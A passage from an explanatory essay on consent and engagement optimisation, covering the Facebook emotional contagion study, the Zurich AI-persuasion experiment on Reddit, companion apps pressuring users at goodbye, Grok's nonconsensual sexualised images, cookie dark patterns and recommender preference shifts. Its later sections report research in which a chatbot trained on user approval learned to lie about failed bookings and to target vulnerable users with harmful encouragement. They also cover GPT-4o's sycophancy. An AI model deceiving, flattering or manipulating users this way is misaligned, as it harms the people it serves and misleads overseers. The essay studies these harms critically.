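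Consent appears to be such a task, although this is an interpretation of the theorem that Skalse and Abate do not make themselves. A user's consent to a feed is valid only if the user can withdraw it. Two platforms could differ only in whether the "stop" button works. On each, a user could agree to the feed, watch it for a year and never press the button.

| | Working button | Broken button |
|---|---|---|
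| What happens | User agrees and watches | User agrees and watches |
| What pressing "stop" would do | End the feed | Nothing |
| Ordinary reward for showing the feed | Some number *r* | The same *r* |
| Reward that depends on being able to stop | +1 | −1 |

If not showing the feed earns 0, the values in the last row make showing it the better choice on the first platform and withholding it the better choice on the second. No ordinary reward can produce both results, because the same things happen on both platforms. Their complete histories would also be the same, since a history records only what people did.

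A designer could avoid the problem by adding a flag to the state for whether withdrawal works. The reward would then be Markovian again, but someone would have to find the right value of the flag for each environment. Skalse and Abate consider this laborious and contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unfamiliar environments. Their objection seems more serious for an AI agent that works on thousands of websites its developers have never seen than for a company that can test its own withdrawal button.

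They find similar limits for tasks with several goals. A single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. This excludes rules such as "reach a minimum level of consent, then maximise engagement". No fixed weights fit this rule, because no amount of engagement makes up for a loss of consent below the minimum, while extra consent above it adds no value. When γ is at least 0.5, designers also cannot build in caution about risk by replacing a total reward with, say, its logarithm.

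All these results assume that a reward must rank every policy correctly to express a task. A Markovian reward can always meet the weaker standard of making one chosen policy optimal, provided that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because real systems rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. They also note that other algorithms can handle many of these tasks. The limits apply to one common kind of reward, and machines may be able to respect consent by other means.

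### Consent between software agents

Singh starts from a software agent that has to decide, while running, whether it has permission to act, rather than from an objective. In one example, an agent that posts pictures for its user, Alice, is about to share one that also shows her friends. It should get the friends' consent too, because the post affects them.

Singh, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, sorts the conditions of valid consent into three groups. The objective conditions are that consent is an observable communication and is given without coercion. The subjective conditions are that the person is mentally capable, pays attention, intends to consent and has true beliefs about the relevant facts. The practical conditions are that consent satisfies rules such as age limits, and that the other party has not misled the person and does not hold them in subjection.

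The distinction between communication and state of mind affects blame. Singh cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who distinguishes acting without real consent, which is wrong, from acting without believing one has consent, which is culpable. If Alice's friend taps "yes" by accident and Alice posts the picture, she wrongs the friend but may be blameless. A company that knows how many people tap its button by accident has less of an excuse.

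Singh's paper is a research agenda and offers no working method. One problem it leaves open is how an agent can ask for explicit consent without becoming tedious. Frequent questions teach people to click without reading, while a single question at the start can leave a company relying on a permission the user has forgotten. A possible compromise comes from medicine, where patients can hand over certain decisions and take them back whenever they like. Alice's friends could tell her agent to post any group picture until they say otherwise, as long as they can easily change their minds and the agent complies.

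## Cases in which consent was left out

A feed or chatbot can score well on engagement while affecting people who never agreed to it, people who have just said they want to stop, and people who have never used it. Companies and researchers have built systems that did each of these. With consent banners, the number of people who clicked "yes" became the objective.

### Experiments on people who did not know

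For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' emotional posts from 689,003 people to find out whether this changed the emotions those people expressed. It treated them much as the imaginary company treated Ben. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) presents the experiment as one of the tests Facebook uses to continually adjust its ranking, so that people see what they will find relevant and engaging. This one tested whether emotional posts are more engaging.

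In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when the person loaded their feed. A second group lost posts with negative words in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Friends' own pages still showed every post. Software counted the positive and negative words in what people wrote that week.

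Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. People who saw fewer negative posts shifted the other way by similar amounts. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. That is a third of the improvement Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook, though they used a different measure.

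It is also uncertain whether anyone's mood changed, since people may match the tone of their friends without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But hiding negative posts gives positive ones a larger share of the feed, so mimicry could still explain much of the increase. The effect on Facebook's own interests was easier to see, as people wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were hidden and 0.3% fewer when negative posts were.

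The researchers wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy and that users had given informed consent by accepting the policy when they opened an account. This claim is weak by the standards of medical ethics, because few people who accept a website's terms expect it to try to shift their emotions. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of data uses only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

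The journal stood by its decision to publish, but in July 2014 its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics board did not need to oversee the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, so neither institution broke a rule, and no one was responsible for asking users for their consent.

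A team at the University of Zurich went through an ethics committee but did not ask the people in its experiment for consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with millions of members. Users state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers measured success by deltas. In one version of the experiment, a model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and another model tailored its argument to the result. In another version, the researchers trained the model on comments that had already won deltas.

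The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the accounts posed as people. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told one of the models that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, which was false. They reported in their draft that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

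The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had finished. The moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university's ethics committee issued a warning to the lead researcher. The researchers said that the question was important and that telling people in advance would have ruined the test. They later agreed not to publish, so the people they had deceived did not get the benefit of a published study.

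Defenders of such experiments point out that nobody consented to the ordinary feed either. Facebook was already hiding many of the posts people's friends wrote, using a formula it kept changing. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, argued in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that critics suffer from an "A/B illusion". Suppose a company doesn't know whether ranking A or ranking B makes people sadder. Few people object if it gives everyone A on a hunch, but many object if it gives half of them A and half B to compare the results, even though the test would reveal the worse ranking and, if the hunch was wrong, spare half the users from it. Meyer and colleagues later found this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who often objected to a test of two policies even though they would have accepted either policy for everyone.

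This is a good defence of most A/B tests, but it fits these two experiments less well because it assumes that either version would be reasonable to give everybody. Facebook had no plan to remove friends' good news from everyone's feed, and no forum would adopt a policy of posting comments from invented rape victims. If untested changes also affect people without their permission, a company could ask permission for all drastic changes, tested or not. Asking need not spoil the result, because a platform could ask users once whether they are willing to take part in experiments that may affect their mood, and then not tell the volunteers which week the experiment runs.

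### Pressure at the point of leaving

People usually withdraw consent to continuing a conversation by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or a romantic partner, respond when users do this. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so longer conversations tend to be worth more to the companies that run them.

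Many users say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose with conversation length. A developer can therefore detect quite easily when a user is leaving.

The researchers held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, said goodbye, and classified the reply. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The apps' replies were genuine. PolyBuzz responded with emotional pressure 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, never did. One exception is too few to show that a company's legal form or aims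 make the difference, but it does show that a companion app can accept a goodbye without emotional pressure.

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion app the researchers had built. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Participants could end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The plain goodbye was worded slightly differently for this second group.

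| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user has not given an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
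| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five forms of pressure kept people chatting longer than the plain goodbye did. This is partly unsurprising, since a promise of one more thing practically requires a reply. In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, that promise raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change expected enjoyment, so greater enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The promise worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

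The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to the pressure. About three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. All of these messages, including the refusals, count in the app's favour in a log of engagement.

A developer who used a short A/B test on messages sent to choose between the six replies would reject the plain goodbye. If the test ran long enough to count people who quit the app, the developer would probably also reject the arm-grabbing and the pleading. The developer might well keep the hook, because although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, it made them no more inclined to leave the app or complain about it. The freedom to leave thus protects users mainly from pressure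 they resent.

An important weakness of the experiment is that its participants said goodbye because the instructions told them to. Someone with a train to catch might be much harder to delay. The participants also had no history with the chatbot, and a person who has confided in a companion for a year might be easier to delay. The ratings in the last column are guesses about what people would do with an imaginary app, and people do not always act on such intentions.

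De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pressure comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. Companions might learn clinginess from fiction and romantic dialogue without anyone tuning them for time spent. In at least one case, though, developers asked for very similar behaviour. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes instructions from the source code of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The code described a companion called Ani as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive of the user. It also included instructions for other companions to leave users wanting more and to add a question or a story whenever the conversation stalled.

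### People in other people's pictures

Some people affected by a system do not appear in its logs as users. In December 2025 xAI gave everyone on X access to Grok's image editing. A user could ask Grok's account to alter someone else's photograph, and the account would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, in revealing clothes or sexual poses.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest in Grok's image generation surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's output over nine days then rose about fourteenfold, from 311,762 images to over 4.4 million.

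The best-known estimate of how many Grok images were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days beginning on 29 December and used an AI tool to sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period gives about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that number is so small, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

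These figures do not measure how many people were depicted without their consent. The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear, and its researchers did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The three million images therefore include pictures of invented people and, presumably, some that users requested of themselves in swimwear. The CCDH is also a long-standing critic of Musk, who sued it in 2023.

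Other counts still make its figure believable. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% most likely showed sexualised women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women. Multiplying those two figures gives 43%, very close to Conger and colleagues' estimate. The most important number for consent is how many of the images altered a photograph of a real person, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

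X's engagement data probably looked excellent. On 6 January Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, announced that engagement had surged over four days to the highest level in X's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that worldwide daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Some of that growth may reflect publicity about the scandal more than demand for the images.

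X can log who requests an image and who views it, but the person pictured may not have an account. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS News in January that others can post photographs of people who have never joined X, or of their children. Only users can block, report or tap "not interested", so someone without an account could suffer serious harm from an image without changing X's engagement data.

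Even a user's objection may improve a system's score on its proxy objective. On 5 January one woman told Grok to delete a sexualised image of her and said she had not given permission. If she posted this as a reply, it counted as engagement.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, also objected. She told CBS that Grok confirmed she did not consent and said it would stop, but then produced more images of her, which grew more explicit. In January she sued xAI, which had allowed users to generate such images, including one based on a photograph of her at 14, according to Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*. This is the account of a plaintiff who was also in a custody dispute with Musk. If it is accurate, Grok could recognise her refusal, but apparently nothing made it apply that refusal to later requests from other users.

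It is harder to establish how far xAI's own choices led to all this. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the company loosened its safeguards against sexual content to attract and keep users. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of whom spoke anonymously, and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not answer their detailed questions. The evidence for the main claims varies in strength.

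| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Grok posted millions of images in early January, a large share of them sexualised | Public posts, which three organisations sampled separately |
| xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual and disturbing material | A copy of the waiver; two former employees confirmed receiving it |
| Companion characters had instructions to hold users' attention | Source code that the Post obtained and verified |
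| Musk repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok | Two unnamed people |
| X's safety teams warned managers that the tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| By summer 2025 xAI no longer told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data | Two unnamed people |
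| From spring 2025, Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone | One worker's estimate |

The documents show that xAI wanted sexual content and companions that held people's attention, but not that anyone weakened the safeguards on editing photographs to raise "user active seconds". That metric measured time in conversation, whereas the flood of images came from a feature inside X. The case for a link depends on the unnamed sources and on allegations not yet tested in court. If the sources are right about the warnings, managers knew about the danger to the people depicted and went ahead, so leaving out consent would have been a choice.

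xAI has mostly blamed users. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes produces unexpected results, which the company then fixes. A post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*), though a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers think. X called the incidents "isolated cases" (Knobloch, *Media report*), which is hard to reconcile with any of the three counts. In July xAI filed its first suit against a user, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

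People who ask for such images are responsible for doing so, but the number of images also depended on what the company allowed. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, and the number dropped sharply. About a week later X stopped Grok's account on the platform from putting real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app continued to make such images for some time, at least in the United States.

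Most of the legal proceedings are unfinished. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act in January and had announced no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the act had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". The people depicted were therefore missing from X's risk reports as well as from its engagement data. A separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December. In October, the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own Grok investigation.

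On 23 November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued X, its parent company SpaceX and the AI subsidiary formerly known as xAI under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product, so that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The subsidiary replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and that it had acted promptly against "bad actors". Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). If a court counted each image as a violation, the total could be enormous, and the company would then have a financial reason to consider the people depicted.

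Private plaintiffs have also sued, including three teenagers from Tennessee who filed a class action in March. In another proposed class action, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive images as training data (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If so, each image made without consent would help train the system to make more.

### Consent as a conversion rate

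European law generally requires a website to get a visitor's informed and freely given consent before it tracks them for advertising with *cookies*, small files stored in their browser. Websites use consent banners to request and record this permission. Sites earn more from visitors they can track, and many buy their banners from specialist firms, some of which advertise A/B testing of layout and wording as a way to raise the acceptance rate. The objective is then the share of visitors who click "accept", which includes people who did not freely consent because they would have refused if refusing had been as easy.

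Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, measured how common such designs were and what effect they had. They collected the consent banners of 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading suppliers, and checked them against three minimal legal conditions: the visitor must actively agree, refusing everything must be as easy as accepting it, and no box may start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

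In one experiment, 40 people used a browser extension that showed them consent banners of different designs as they visited websites. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen, so that refusing took an extra step, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference. The sample was small, but each person responded to many banners, and the effect of removing the button was large.

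Suppose half of a site's visitors accept when "accept all" and "reject all" are both on the first screen, and 73% accept when "reject all" is on the second. Almost a third of the permissions the site collects with the second layout come from people who would have refused with the first. The site cannot identify these people from its records, because every acceptance looks the same. Its legal department and its advertisers may both take the higher figure as good news.

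Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomised the cookie banners that people saw while browsing and found that users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not steer them. Hiding options behind extra clicks strongly affected their choices, while purely visual tricks such as highlighting a button had a smaller effect. Some people evidently either don't mind tracking or mind it less than reading about it. Even a neutral banner cannot distinguish these two groups, and only the first has given anything like informed consent.

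Regulators have had some success against the crudest designs, because they can count clicks from outside without knowing what visitors think. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, on the grounds that refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe within months.

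In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova and colleagues (2024) showed 3,947 people in France one of six cookie banner designs and then tested them on neutral banners. The first design still influenced their choices. The study covered only a short period, so the influence may fade. While it lasts, even a website that gives the accept and reject buttons equal prominence will collect some answers that an earlier website's design helped to produce.

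## Systems that change what people want

The design of one cookie banner can affect how people answer the next. Many people use feeds and chatbots every day, so these systems have far more opportunity to influence them. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants, caused by the system serving them.

Suppose a man joins a video app for its cooking and football. A year later he mostly watches street fights, and he says in a survey that he enjoys them and wants more. If the app explains how it picks videos and asks whether to continue, he sincerely says yes. His survey answers and his informed consent both suggest that the app is treating him well, but he would have refused this feed a year ago, and the app helped to produce both his enjoyment and his agreement.

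This case is hardest for desire theories of welfare, because they measure how well the man's life goes by desires that the app can change. A hedonist can still ask whether he is happier than he would have been without the app. Appealing to what Parfit calls global desires helps somewhat, since the man may still want not to be someone who spends his evenings on fights, but a year of videos could change that desire too.

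A platform can't treat every shift as a harm either. Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want, often to their lasting benefit, and the man might have tired of cooking videos anyway. Judging the app requires knowing what he would otherwise have wanted and how the change came about.

### Kinds of influence

Persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh. Manipulation bypasses their judgment, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a fear. Habit formation makes an action come more easily through repetition, whatever the person thinks of it. In ordinary learning, people's wants change because they find out what something is like, as when someone tries olives and likes them.

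Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation even when every statement is true. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking chatbot that, after failing to buy a plane ticket, asked the customer whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The weather may have been a good reason to stay at home, but the chatbot mentioned it to avoid reporting the failure.

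Manipulation and habit formation can use the same technique. A language app and a gambling app might both send a reminder at the hour when a user is usually bored. The language app's reminder seems helpful if the user wanted a daily habit, but an app can also influence whether people want one.

Learning can become persuasion when someone else chooses what a person learns. If a feed shows only stories about local crime, and all of them are accurate, its readers learn facts, but the selection can also persuade them that the area is dangerous.

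A trial run with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates the boundary between learning and habit. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). Among those told to discuss impersonal topics, neither share changed much.

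Some of this looks like learning. In separate experiments, a five-minute conversation raised people's opinion of the AI's emotional support, even among those who had asked for a human. But daily conversations and reminders can also form a habit, and the survey answers can't distinguish learning from habit. They also don't show whom people later turned to in a crisis.

### Why long-run engagement can reward a shift

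Suppose someone clicks on half the items in a varied feed. If the feed switches to celebrity gossip, they click on 40% of the first 100 items, but they develop a taste for it and click on 70% of the rest. After 100 items, the varied feed has 50 clicks and the gossip feed has 40. The two feeds have equal clicks at 150 items, and after 1,000 the gossip feed has 670 and the varied feed has 500.

A ranker that maximises the chance of the next click will keep the feed varied, but one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over 1,000 items will switch to gossip if it learns that sequences of gossip end in more clicks. Nobody has to program it to change users' tastes, or even to represent them.

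In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give reasons why some tastes might yield more engagement than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. More predictable users are also easier to serve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the gossip example. In its setting, a person has one of two sets of preferences, and the system can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, and the system's *horizon* (how far ahead it counts rewards) is long enough, every optimal strategy includes the switch.

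Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets the next click but reduces the user's trust in the platform, so a system that optimises only for the next click will always show it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### A simulated feed that moved its users

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that, before deploying a new recommender, companies forecast how it would shift users' preferences and penalise it for suspicious shifts. The researchers tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly.

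Each simulated user's taste was a direction, like a compass bearing, and users got more value from items that pointed the same way. All users' tastes started near 130°. At each step, the recommender offered a selection of items, and the user usually picked one they valued. Their taste then moved towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy easily, a rule adapted from an economic model of how people choose their preferences. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there.

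The table shows total engagement and how much the chosen items would have been worth to users with two other sets of tastes. "Natural" tastes are those users would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
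| Long-run, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by showing people things that would have been worthless to them when they started. The penalty reversed this but reduced long-run engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company probably would not. The values in the last row are high partly because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise the sum of all three columns.

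These results assume perfect knowledge of how tastes change. A company would have to learn that from users' past choices, so the researchers trained a neural network to do it from simulated histories. The network's forecasts still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they overestimated the sum of the unpenalised system's three scores, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

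Using a person's initial tastes as the baseline would penalise every departure from them and so discourage learning, which is why the researchers added the natural baseline. Ideally, it would describe how a person's tastes would develop if they could see and take in everything available. A random feed is a crude substitute, because on a site full of gossip it would mostly show gossip. Both baselines also penalise a recommender that introduces someone to music they come to love.

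The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a setting the researchers built to reward it. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Whose preferences count

The 2024 paper asks what a system should maximise if it can change the person it serves. In its opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about health until she eats badly without guilt. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

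Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves doesn't settle this, because it assumes the reflective self's preferences are fixed, and here they have changed.

Two further examples show how simple answers fail. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos and would value the first one at −100, but watching it would turn him into a believer who values each further video at +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

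Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count.

| Preferences the system serves | Where this fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections, so it converts Bob even sooner |
| Those the person starts with | Makes Derek miserable; keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
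| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them; still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Those of each moment, but only if the system leaves their development unchanged | Rules out teaching and therapy, and may permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Shows clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
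| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | One objection is enough to block an action, so the system may never act |

The last answer is the safest and would suit some cases, such as a tutor whom a student would welcome both before and after the lessons. It would leave Bob alone, but it would also block much that people later value, because some version of them would have objected.

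Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematical model can describe both good and bad influence. If Bob's conspiracy videos were piano lessons that he resented at first and came to love, every number could stay the same, yet many people would want the system to encourage him. Serving only "unmanipulated" preferences therefore requires a judgment about which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can do this acceptably, since people without a theory of how to help friends whose wants change still manage to help them.

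### What deployed feeds have changed

The best field evidence of a feed changing people's minds concerns political opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. There were nearly 5,000 participants, according to Bocconi University. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction, for example on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect.

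The accounts that people followed may explain this asymmetry. According to Nature Asia, users on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off, like Meta's in 2020, could therefore miss changes it has already caused.

The ranker in the X experiment may have promoted these posts because they were already popular, changing opinions as a side effect. The experiment does not show that it favoured them because converts are easier to engage. Short exposure also seems to have little effect. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people slanted video recommendations in four experiments and found limited effects, but participants watched for only 23 minutes on average (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*).

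A change in clicks is weaker evidence of a preference shift than a change in opinions, because the recommender changes too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform's campaign for a social cause left users more engaged after it ended. The evidence suggested that this was because the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign. Someone looking only at activity could easily have concluded that users' tastes had changed.

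Deployed feeds can change people's opinions and whom they follow. The evidence that recommenders gain engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to serve still comes mainly from simulations.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues studied a similar incentive in chatbots in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to respond more as it had in the conversations that earned approval.

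In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, agreed with extreme political views, and encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the drug and theft conversations, all users at first rewarded encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, and described those users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that this result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

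This is an extreme version of the problem with averages. Almost any randomly chosen conversation would have looked fine, and the chatbot's average rating was higher because it treated the vulnerable users differently.

The attempted fixes had mixed results:

- Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk customers out of their trips, which is harder to detect.
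- Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often detected no change. With the added safety examples, some scores improved while the harmful behaviour remained.

The users were simulated, and the models are old and were small for their time, although the effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. The chatbot also maximised ratings over only one or two exchanges, because training over longer conversations was unstable. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses users already have, but not that it can reshape a person's wants over months to earn better ratings later.

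### The GPT-4o update

A milder form of the problem reached real users within months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

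Before the launch, the model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

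By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures for how much the ratings contributed. But it closely matches what one would expect when the proxy objective is immediate approval. The A/B test couldn't correct the mistake because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the training.

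### What flattery does to people

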